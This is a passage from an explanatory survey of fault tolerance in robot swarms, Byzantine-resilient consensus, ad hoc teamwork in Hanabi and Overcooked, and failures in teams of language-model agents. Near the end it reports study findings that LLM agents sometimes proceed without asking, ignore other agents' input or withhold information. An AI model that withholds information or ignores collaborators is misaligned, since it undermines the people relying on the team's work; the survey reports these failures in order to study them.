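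People's scores stayed high even in the harshest conditions, and communication raised them only a little. Without communication, the GPT-4 agents' scores fell sharply as conditions got worse. Communication helped the agents considerably, but they still scored below people and did badly when disruptions were both frequent and severe. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people left a tree's last apples unpicked, while the GPT-4 agents tended to take them. Groups that communicated shared the apples slightly less equally, probably because they kept the bot away from the trees.

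The follow-up compares every group with a common baseline rather than with its own undisturbed run. Otherwise, a group that always harvested badly could look resilient because disruption made little difference to it. But with a common baseline, a group can score well by always harvesting carefully, so part of people's advantage may not come from how they respond to disruption. People also saw the orchard on a screen, while GPT-4 worked from written descriptions. Newer models might do much better.

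## Faulty team members and shared failures

A robot can harm its group by breaking down or sending false readings, as well as by being greedy. Whether spare robots protect the team depends on how a broken robot affects the others and whether robots fail separately or together.

### When more robots help

Suppose a team has ten robots, and each works for the whole mission with probability 0.9, whatever happens to the rest. If any eight can do the job, the team succeeds with probability

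0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.93.

The three terms are the chances of no failures, one failure and two failures. If one failed robot can stop all the others, for example by blocking the only tunnel, the team succeeds only if all ten robots work, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Now suppose that any eight robots are enough again, but there is also a 2% chance of a fault that stops every robot, such as a bad software update. The team then succeeds 0.98 × 0.93 ≈ 91% of the time. The effect of adding robots is very different in the three cases:

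| Robots in the team | Any eight are enough | Any eight are enough, with a 2% shared fault | One failed robot stops the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 42% | 43% |
| 10 | 93% | 91% | 35% |
| 12 | 99.6% | 97.6% | 28% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 98.0% | 21% |

The possibility of a shared fault limits success to 98%, however many robots the team has. With twelve robots, halving the chance of that fault raises success to 98.6%.

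Researchers often assume that the first case applies to robot swarms, large groups of simple robots that act on what they sense nearby, without central control. Winfield and Nembrini point out in *Safety in Numbers* (2006) that people often call swarms robust but less often support the claim with analysis or experiments.

### Robots that anchor a swarm

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) tested the claim with ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. An e-puck could tell whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, which made the whole group drift towards the beacon. This required at least five robots.

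A robot could fail in three ways:

- **Everything fails.** The dead robot becomes an obstacle, and the others drive around it.
- **The infrared sensors fail.** The robot may wander off and get lost, which leaves the swarm with one member fewer.
- **Only the motors fail.** The robot can't move but still sends out its signal, so the others treat it as a member of the group and try to stay close to it.

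The third failure is the worst because the broken robot holds the swarm back. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the swarm took to get away from failed robots. They call this the swarm's "self-repair time", although the swarm abandons the robots instead of repairing them.

| Failure | Average time to get away (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 |
| One dead robot | 387 |
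| Two dead robots | 453 |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 |

Two dead robots delayed the swarm by about two minutes, while a single robot with failed motors delayed it by about nine. When two robots had failed motors, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs and left up to three healthy robots behind in those six. The times varied a lot between runs, but the difference between the two kinds of failure is large.

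To estimate what happens in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a "k-out-of-N" model, in which a swarm of N robots works as long as at least k of them do. If a robot runs for M hours on average before it fails, it is still working after t hours with probability p = e^(−t/M), and the swarm's reliability is

R = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N−i), summed from i = k to N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. With N = 10, k = 5 and M = 8 hours, this gives 99.5% after 100 minutes and 71% after 300. In this version, adding robots makes the swarm more reliable.

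The second version takes anchoring into account. The swarm always recovered when one robot in ten lost its motors, but not when two did, so Bjerknes and Winfield assume that it can tolerate failures in 10% of its members. A larger swarm also takes longer to recover, because its width grows in proportion to √N and its speed falls by the same factor. The time it needs to leave a broken robot behind therefore grows in proportion to N, at about 88 seconds per robot. The swarm fails if more than 10% of its robots break down during that time.

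In this model, reliability falls from about 97% with 10 robots to 90% with 20 and 50% with 40, because a larger swarm takes longer to recover and has more robots that can fail in the meantime. A swarm of N robots needs 88N seconds to recover. If robots last 8 hours (28,800 seconds) on average, roughly 88N²/28,800 of them fail in that time. The swarm can tolerate 0.1N failures, and expected failures exceed that limit above roughly 33 robots. Tripling the average life to 24 hours makes a swarm of 70 as reliable as a swarm of 20 was before.

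The exact sizes are not very reliable, because the 10% limit comes from experiments with only ten robots, the 8-hour life comes from records of other kinds of robot, and the model assumes that every failure is of the worst type. The result also applies only to tasks that require robots to interact. If each robot can do the job alone, as when several robots pick up litter in a park, extra robots mostly speed up the work. Still, the study is a clear counterexample to the idea that swarms are robust by default.

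### Detecting and fixing broken robots

If adding robots doesn't solve the problem, the swarm has to deal with the broken ones. Bjerknes and Winfield mention an earlier method, inspired by fireflies that flash in unison, in which working robots detect a failed one and physically remove it. The method is better suited to robots that have failed completely than to those that have partly failed, since a robot with broken motors may keep flashing normally.

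Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, has robots look for faults in each other by using internal models to predict what a healthy teammate would do and comparing this with what the teammate does. O'Keeffe (2019), in *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms*, argues that the swarm should diagnose faults as well as detect them. This seems right, since a robot with blocked sensors might still be able to follow a teammate home, but one with broken motors has to wait for someone to move it.

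More recent methods are designed to act before a robot fails. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) notes that many faults develop gradually and applies predictive maintenance, in which the swarm resolves a potential fault before it interferes with operation. In almost all the cases tested, this did as well as or better than waiting for faults to appear, but it can't help with faults that come without warning.

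### Agreeing on a value when some robots send false ones

A robot that moves perfectly well can still harm its team if it is Byzantine, meaning that it sends false or inconsistent information, through a fault or on purpose. Teams often have to agree on a number, such as a temperature, a direction or a meeting time. A simple method is for each robot to repeatedly replace its value with the average of its own and those of its neighbours, the robots it can hear. But a single robot that never changes its value, for example because its sensor is stuck, can then pull all the others to that value.

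LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, study a rule that filters out extreme values first. The designers choose a number F, the most false reporters they want to tolerate. At each step, every robot:

1. collects its neighbours' values;
2. drops the F highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F;
3. drops the F lowest of those below its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F;
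4. averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose a robot at position 10 receives the values 9, 11, 12 and 100 from its neighbours and allows for one faulty neighbour (F = 1). It drops the highest and lowest values, 100 and 9, then averages 10, 11 and 12 and moves to 11. A plain average of all five values would give 28.4. The robot doesn't need to identify the faulty neighbour, but it probably discards an honest report of 9 as well.

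As long as no honest robot has more than F faulty neighbours, the honest robots' values stay within their starting range. LeBlanc and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network of 14 members, one of them hostile. With plain averaging, the hostile member pulled the others outside their original range and prevented agreement. With the filter, the others agreed on a value inside the range, but the hostile member could still determine that value by picking one in the range and sticking to it.

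This is harmless if all the honest thermometers read between 19 and 21 degrees. It is less reassuring if the honest values are far apart, or if a value between two good ones is bad. For example, if half of a team proposes to pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average path leads into the pillar.

### The cost in radio links

The filter keeps values in range whatever the network looks like, but the robots reach agreement only if enough of them can hear each other. Suppose that at most F robots are faulty, and that each faulty robot sends the same false value to everyone who hears it. Take any two groups of robots with no member in common, and call a robot "well connected" if it hears at least F + 1 robots outside its own group. At least one of these conditions must then hold:

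- every robot in the first group is well connected;
- every robot in the second group is well connected;
- the two groups together contain at least F + 1 well-connected robots.

If S₁ and S₂ are the groups, and X₁ and X₂ are their well-connected members, this means

|X₁| = |S₁|, or |X₂| = |S₂|, or |X₁| + |X₂| ≥ F + 1.

For example, one group might start with a low value while everyone else starts higher. A robot in the low group drops up to F of the higher values it hears, so it needs to hear at least F + 1 of them to keep one. A single well-connected robot isn't enough, because it might be faulty. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the honest robots always reach agreement if every pair of groups meets the condition, and that faulty robots can prevent agreement if some pair doesn't.

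A network that looks well connected can still fail this test. In one of their examples, eight robots form two groups of four. Each robot hears everyone in its own group and two robots in the other, so five robots would have to be lost to split the network. With F = 2, if one group starts at 0 and the other at 100, every robot drops the only two values it hears from the other group. The groups never agree, even though no robot is faulty. With F = 1, the same network would reach agreement even with one faulty robot. Choosing a larger F for safety can therefore prevent agreement.

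When faulty robots can send different values to different neighbours, it is enough if, for any two separate groups, at least one contains a robot that hears 2F + 1 others outside its group. This condition is also enough for teams with many faulty robots, provided that no honest robot hears more than F of them.

Tolerating faulty robots requires many radio links. Even under the first condition, each robot needs at least 2F neighbours. A team of 20 therefore needs at least 60 two-way links to tolerate three faulty robots, while 19 are enough to connect the team without any protection. A team of 21 needs all 210 possible links, one between every pair, to tolerate ten faulty robots.

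Designers can build a suitable network by starting with a small one that meets the condition and linking each new robot to at least 2F + 1 existing members. For F = 1, a team of 20 that grows this way from three fully linked robots has at least 54 links. Checking an existing network is much harder. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, note that methods for computing a network's exact level of protection scale poorly with the number of robots. They work out the fewest links that give a team the greatest possible protection, and how to arrange them.

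Robots in a tunnel can't choose which others are within radio range, though. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) warns that conditions like these may be hard to satisfy in practice. The network only has to satisfy them regularly, not all the time. When LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half of the links at random in nine out of every ten steps, their simulated network still reached agreement, but more slowly. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the demanding condition as the trade-off for a method that is easy to compute. Older methods need fewer links but require each robot to know more about the network and do more calculation.

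It also matters which robots are faulty. In another of LeBlanc and colleagues' examples, two particular members can block agreement if they are faulty, but the others still agree if a different pair is faulty. Prorok and colleagues describe a similar pattern in complex networks generally, where the best designs withstand random failures but even they are vulnerable to targeted attacks.

### Making false reports expensive

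The filter keeps no record of earlier steps, so a robot that has sent a thousand false values can send another. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) make robots pay for their reports. Each robot stores a copy of a blockchain, a shared record that a majority must agree on. A program in the record manages the payments.

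In the experiments, small wheeled robots wandered over black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white ones, which was 25%. Sending an estimate cost 40 tokens. Once the program had received as many estimates as there were robots, it discarded those more than 20 percentage points from the current shared estimate and averaged the rest into a new one. Senders of accepted estimates got their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens the others had lost. If 13 of 16 estimates passed, for example, each of the 13 senders gained about 9 tokens. All the robots received a basic income of 20 tokens at a time, at longer and longer intervals. A robot whose estimates kept failing the test therefore soon ran out of tokens and could rarely send another.

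Strobel and colleagues tested this with 24 real robots, up to nine of which always reported 0% white tiles. With no false reporters, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. With nine, it stayed below 2.2 points, though agreement took longer. A plain average would have been off by about 9 points, because nine of 24 robots reporting 0% would pull a true value of 25% down to about 16%. Simulated robots that sent random values did no more damage than those that sent 0%. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below 3 points.

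A plain average is easy to beat. If all 24 reports could be collected in one place, their median would also be fairly close to 25%, so the experiments don't show that robots need tokens to resist this kind of fault. The blockchain is more useful as a common record that no single robot could alter, which the robots maintained even though they could exchange data only within 10 centimetres and were often out of contact.

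Robots that sent less extreme false reports would also do better. If six of the 24 robots reported 10% instead of 0%, their reports would pass the test and earn rewards, while pulling the shared estimate down to about 21%. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter Byzantine robots could get around their rules, and that the system fails if most of the robots are Byzantine. The rules can also penalise honest robots. In one run, two honest robots sent inaccurate estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the rest. Finally, the record grows by at most one block every 15 seconds, which is fast enough for counting tiles but too slow for avoiding collisions.

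### Why team members fail together

Filters and tokens both favour robots that agree with each other. This fails when many robots make the same mistake. Suppose most of a team uses an old map that puts an exit 40 metres away, and one robot has measured the true distance, 10 metres. If F = 1, a robot whose own estimate is 40 and that receives 40, 40, 40 and 10 drops the 10. The token scheme would charge the robot that is right and reward the others.

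Failures like this are called common-cause failures, and they can start in many ways. Robots with the same software share its bugs, and a faulty update can reach all of them overnight. Robots with vision systems trained on the same images may all overlook the same glass door. Robots that use the same radio network all lose contact when it goes down. The cause can also lie outside the team, as in the San Francisco blackout, when many Waymo cars requested help from the same remote agents at once.

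An obvious remedy is to have different people build the parts separately. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether this makes the parts' failures independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million test cases.

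On average, each program failed in fewer than one case in a thousand. But in 1,255 cases at least two of them failed together, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. In a few cases, eight failed at once. Several programmers had made mistakes in the same places without copying each other, because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

Students wrote the programs, all for a single problem, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere. But the mechanism probably applies to robots too. A dim corridor with a wet floor is difficult for almost any vision system, whoever built it. Language models from different companies may also make the same errors.

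### What diversity can and cannot do

Correlated failures reduce the value of diversity but don't eliminate it. Suppose three programs vote on each decision and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in about 0.03% of cases. If all three are wrong together in one case in a thousand and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.12% of cases. That is about four times the rate for fully independent errors, but still about an eighth of the rate for a single program.

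Diversity works best against causes of failure that designers can identify. Smoke that blinds every camera in a team affects radar much less, so a team with both kinds of sensor is more likely to detect something. In an example from Ramachandran and colleagues, a high-flying robot whose high-resolution camera fails may be able to rely on a lower-flying teammate with a lower-resolution camera.

A mixed team still needs enough robots of each kind to do the job without the other. If the job takes eight robots and the team has five with cameras and five with radar, smoke that blocks the cameras leaves only five working, and the team fails. The team would need at least eight of each to survive the loss of either kind. If the job needs both kinds at once, mixing them gives no protection against losing either one.

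Different sensors or programs also can't correct a mistake in the instructions that everyone received. If the specification gives the wrong width for a doorway, every team that follows it will build a robot that gets stuck. Diversity also means that engineers have to maintain several designs, and the robots may have more trouble sharing data, such as the maps that the CSIRO robots exchanged underground.

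Some shared causes of failure have simpler remedies than a second design. An operator can install a software update on a few robots first and wait a week before updating the rest. If the update is faulty, the team loses only those few robots. In the ten-robot example, where any eight are enough, the operator could update two at a time so that a bad update alone wouldn't stop the mission. But it would leave no spares, so one ordinary breakdown at the same time would stop it.

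## Working with unfamiliar partners

A team with no spare robots left may have to borrow one from somebody else, and the newcomer may never have worked with the others. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) compares this to strangers in a foreign park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They have the same goal, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and they may not speak the same language.

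Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with partners without having trained together or agreed on conventions. Unlike robots that trade favours, these partners already share a goal, so they only have to work out how to help.

### Why agents that train together fail with strangers

Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor, and each can keep to its own left or its own right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they block each other and score 0. One pair of robots has practised together and always keeps left, while another pair always keeps right. Both pairs score 1 every time. But if a robot from the first pair replaces one in the second, the mixed pair scores 0 every time, which is worse than the 0.5 they would average by choosing at random. Each convention works within its own pair, so more practice there would never reveal the problem.

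Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, playing a huge number of games with copies of themselves. This has worked very well in competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why it works less well in cooperative ones. An agent wins more easily when a human opponent makes an unexpected mistake, but when a human partner makes one, both lose points, especially if the agent was relying on the right move.

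In the card game Hanabi, agents that play well with a familiar partner can fail with a new one. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only a few hints about colour or number. They score up to 25 points by stacking cards in order. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that mixed pairs of separately trained agents scored barely more than zero. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with agents that had learned separately by the same method. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it as an instruction to play the second card.

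### Learning from people's games

Carroll and colleagues tried to prepare agents for human partners by training them with a neural network that imitated people. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained the network on half of them to predict what a person would do next. They then trained an agent to score as highly as possible with the network as its partner. In most kitchens the agent had to start with self-play, because otherwise it tended to leave all the work to the network.

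Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the imitation person scored higher than the agents trained only with other agents. In the other two, it scored about as high as the better of them. The self-play agents were inflexible. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, and waited for soup from it while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

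The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games that were incomplete or in which people seemed to be blocking the agent on purpose. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them is reasonable in a test of cooperation, but a robot in a public place will meet people who step in front of it to see how it reacts.

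### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues studied zero-shot coordination, in which unfamiliar partners must cooperate from the first move. Their method, Other-Play, needs no human data and prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels.

In one simple example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained through self-play settle on one of the nine, since these pay most. But two agents that trained separately will pick the same one only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They should both choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

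To find such choices, Other-Play randomly relabels the game for one partner during training. If π₁ and π₂ are the partners' strategies, J is their expected score and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, the method maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ.

In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. The partner may see the blue cards as red, so "blue" can't become a secret code for "play your second card". The method can't help when every good option looks the same, as in the corridor, where it would do no better than tossing a coin.

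Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task, in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

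Scores with a familiar partner barely changed, so you couldn't tell from them how differently the agents play with unfamiliar partners. Card prediction alone helped about as much as Other-Play, probably because it encourages agents to act on the information the hints actually contain.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game of Hanabi with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged about 21 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so good scores with other agents don't guarantee good scores with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*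 (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website, but the comparison is rough because the players were different.

### Practising with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an Overcooked agent with a varied set of partners. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and when training ended. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96 copies. The copies no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

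The new agent needed to practise with partners that weren't fully trained. When it played with an imitation of a human player, it and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had practised only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the two agents' teams delivered 8.6 and 1.0 soups respectively. An agent that has practised only with experts can't cope with a partner who stands still or wanders about, as a broken robot might.

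In tests with 114 people, this agent achieved a higher average score than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model that imitated people (p < 0.001 for each). However, Strouse and colleagues had only five human games per kitchen to train the imitation models, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

Partners can differ in what they want as well as in skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes. When a person collected only tomatoes, an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In a test of four agents with 25 people in one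 kitchen, this agent was the only one to beat the average score with an expert human partner, though the statistical evidence was not convincing (p = 0.045).

### Working out what a partner is like

An agent can also adapt during the game. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which the agent starts with a list of possible partner types and updates the probability of each one after every move it sees. More recent agents instead use a neural network to summarise the partner's behaviour.

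In the corridor, say that a new partner is equally likely to be a left-keeper or a right-keeper, and that each kind follows its habit 90% of the time. If the partner keeps left once, the probability that it is a left-keeper rises to 90%. If it does so again, the probability is

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 98.8%.

The robot may therefore fail to pass once or twice, but will then nearly always succeed.

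This certainty becomes a problem if somebody replaces the partner without telling the robot. After ten meetings on the left, it takes ten on the right to bring the probability of a left-keeper back down to 50%. A robot that allows for a 5% chance of a change before each meeting adapts much faster. After two meetings on the right, it puts the chance that its partner is now a right-keeper at about 84%. But one odd move by the old partner lowers the robot's confidence from 99% to 65%. If the new partner fits neither type, for example if it has broken down in the middle of the corridor, the robot may still treat it as one or the other.

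Sometimes the better-informed partner should teach. Stone and colleagues describe a mathematical study in which two agents take turns on slot machines and share the winnings. The teacher knows what every machine pays on average, while the learner can't use the best machine and always chooses whichever of the others has the higher average payout so far. Suppose the machines pay 10, 7 and 4 points on average, but the learner has seen the second pay only 3 and the third pay 4, so it will keep choosing the third. If the teacher plays the second machine once and wins 7, the average the learner has seen there rises to 5, and it switches. The teacher gives up 3 points, and the learner then gains about 3 on every turn, so teaching is worthwhile if the learner has at least two turns left.

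### When people prefer the lower-scoring partner

People may not want to work with an agent even if it scores well. In early evidence of this, a 2021 Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues found that people rated the Other-Play agent poorly despite its high scores with other agents. In a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. After each set of four, they rated how well they and the agent had worked together, how much they trusted it and how well they understood it. They also earned up to a dollar for each point of their average score, which gave them a reason to care about scoring well.

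The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was only 0.35, so scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. When an agent that played at random was excluded, scores accounted for about 4%, and how well an agent did with unrelated agents didn't predict its ratings at all. Some agents that learned by trial and error were among the most popular, so people don't simply dislike such agents.

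People seem to react strongly to moves that look senseless. Participants could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent's information already showed that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a playable card one percentage point more often goes with a 26% lower rating. This is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one discarded playable cards more than about 0.5% of the time.

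Strouse and colleagues found a similar mismatch between people's preferences and their scores in Overcooked. People preferred the agent trained with a model that imitated people to one trained in a population of agents, although their scores with the two did not differ significantly.

Researchers should therefore measure both the team's score and people's ratings of the agent. A score shows whether the team did the job, while a rating may indicate whether people would keep working with the agent given a choice. In an experiment they have to finish the game, but at work they might ignore the agent's advice or stop answering its requests for help. Ratings alone would be just as misleading, because people may like an agent that gets little done. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for this purpose, using data from 409 people, 94 of whom played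 Hanabi with a person and with two kinds of agent.

### Whether recent tests measure recovery

The original test for ad hoc teamwork compares two newcomers. It starts with a team that can do a task, replaces a random member with each newcomer in turn, and records the team's scores. After many repetitions, the newcomer with the higher total is considered the better partner. The replacement happens before the task begins, so the test can't show how a team copes when it loses a member halfway through.

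Newer benchmarks mostly keep this design but make the comparisons fairer. *JaxAHT* (2026) gave several training methods the same amount of computation and tested them with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, Hanabi and a food-gathering game. No method was consistently best, and modelling the partner helped mainly when partners had different roles.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a version of Overcooked to test separately how well agents cope with new partners and with new kitchen layouts. It also relays a criticism of older benchmarks, which is that an agent may do badly with a stranger only because the stranger leads it into situations it never met in training. In that case, the score is weak evidence about conventions.

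Language models could avoid some of these difficulties by talking. Two strangers in a corridor don't need a shared convention if one can say "keep left" and the other understands. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether language models can cooperate this way, without joint training or an agreed protocol.

Changing the team partway through a task comes closer to testing recovery. *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026) shows five simulated bodies carrying a table. After 6.7 seconds one lets go and walks away, and the other four keep carrying the table and put it down about ten seconds later. In another run, a fourth body joins three that are already carrying a table. The team never changed during a training run, but each body checks who its teammates are at every step. Two successful runs are too few to show how often this works. The bodies also all follow the same learned policy, so they are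 hardly unfamiliar partners.

| Test | When the partner changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stone and colleagues | Before the task | Total score |
| Overcooked and Hanabi studies with people | Before the game | Average score, sometimes preference |
| *JaxAHT* | Before the game | Average score |
| *One Policy, Many Bodies* | While carrying the table | Whether the team finishes, in two runs |

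An average can hide the difference between a team that recovers and one that doesn't. Suppose two teams each deliver five soups a minute for ten minutes, and then one partner on each team is replaced. The first team drops to three a minute and stays there. The second delivers nothing for four minutes while it adjusts, then returns to five. After 20 minutes both have delivered 80 soups, but after 30 the second team is 20 ahead.

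## Language-model agents that ask each other or people

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web search or a code editor. These agents are easy to combine into teams because they can describe what they need in words, even to an unfamiliar partner. An agent can ask another agent for a fact, pass on part of the job or request a check of its work. It can also stop and ask the person who set the task.

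### Four ways to arrange a team

When a team of agents calculates a company's profit, one agent might read a figure in thousands as if it were in millions. Whether the team notices the mistake depends partly on how the agents are connected.

In the simplest team, independent agents each do the whole task and then vote. The vote removes the error if most of the others read the table correctly. But if the words "in thousands" are easy to miss, most of the agents may miss them, and the wrong figure then wins the vote.

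In another common setup, a coordinator splits the task among workers and combines their results. If one worker reports the wrong profit, the coordinator can catch the error by noticing that the profit is larger than the revenue another worker reported. If it doesn't compare the two figures, the error ends up in the final answer. A mistake in the coordinator's instructions reaches every worker.

Agents can also discuss the task as peers, reading each other's answers and revising their own over several rounds. A peer that has seen the words "in thousands" can point them out, but it may also adopt the majority's answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view.

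Finally, one agent can review another's work before anyone uses it. If the first agent took a wrong number from a table, the reviewer will catch the error if it opens the original table, but not if it only checks the arithmetic. In another case from the same paper, a pipeline produced a confident forecast even though its later stages never checked whether the evidence they received had any substance.

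### What goes wrong between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven popular frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. Human experts read records of the agents' conversations and identified 14 types of failure. The experts agreed closely when labelling failures by type, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A language model then helped to label a larger collection of 1,642 records. The systems failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but these rates don't show which framework is best because the systems worked on different tasks.

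The 14 types fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. In one example, an agent told another to log in with an email address to look up some contacts. The second agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it used the email address without asking, and the login failed.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) breaks down failures by these types. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of failures, including 6.8% in which an agent went ahead without asking for clarification, 1.9% in which it ignored another agent's input and 0.8% in which it withheld information. Incorrect verification accounts for another 9.1%. Teaching agents to ask each other more questions would therefore directly prevent only a small share of failures, although an early question might also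 prevent some that occur later and are counted as another type.

### When a team beats a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of team with a single agent. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, leaving out one model on two of the sets, which made 260 combinations of model, task set and setup. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, so each team member had a smaller budget than a single agent. A final step joined the independent agents' answers together without a vote.

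| Average success rate | One agent | Independent agents | Coordinator and workers | Peers in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis gained most from using several agents because the work splits into parts. One agent can read about regulation while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting lost most because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. In a team, the coordinator gave one worker the recipe and another an inventory check, although only the third worker's job was necessary. The team then spent much of its budget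 on messages.

On the sixth set, command-line tasks, independent agents did about as well as a single agent (35% against 34%), while a coordinator lowered success to 28%. This set and the software repairs each had only 20 tasks, so small differences there mean little.

Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases in software repair and command-line work. But on office tasks, agents that discussed the work as peers did slightly better than a single agent, even though a single agent already succeeded at 63% of them. The statistical evidence is also weaker once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. If the threshold is roughly right, teams will help with fewer of today's tasks as single agents improve. That applies only when the team and the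 single agent have equal budgets, though, and a company may be willing to pay for a team that uses far more computation.

### How fast errors grow

The same study gives two very different estimates of how much a team multiplies errors. The first uses the records of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The second divides the team's failure rate by a single agent's. The table below shows the second measure, calculated from the average success rates that Kim, Gu and colleagues report.

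| Arrangement | Error growth estimated from records | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers in discussion | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator, with workers who also talk to each other | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Coordinator and workers | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

The paper puts the failure ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these averages imply. Either way, the figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents give users 17 times as many wrong answers. It also did little to predict a team's success once the researchers accounted for other factors, such as efficiency (p = 0.658).

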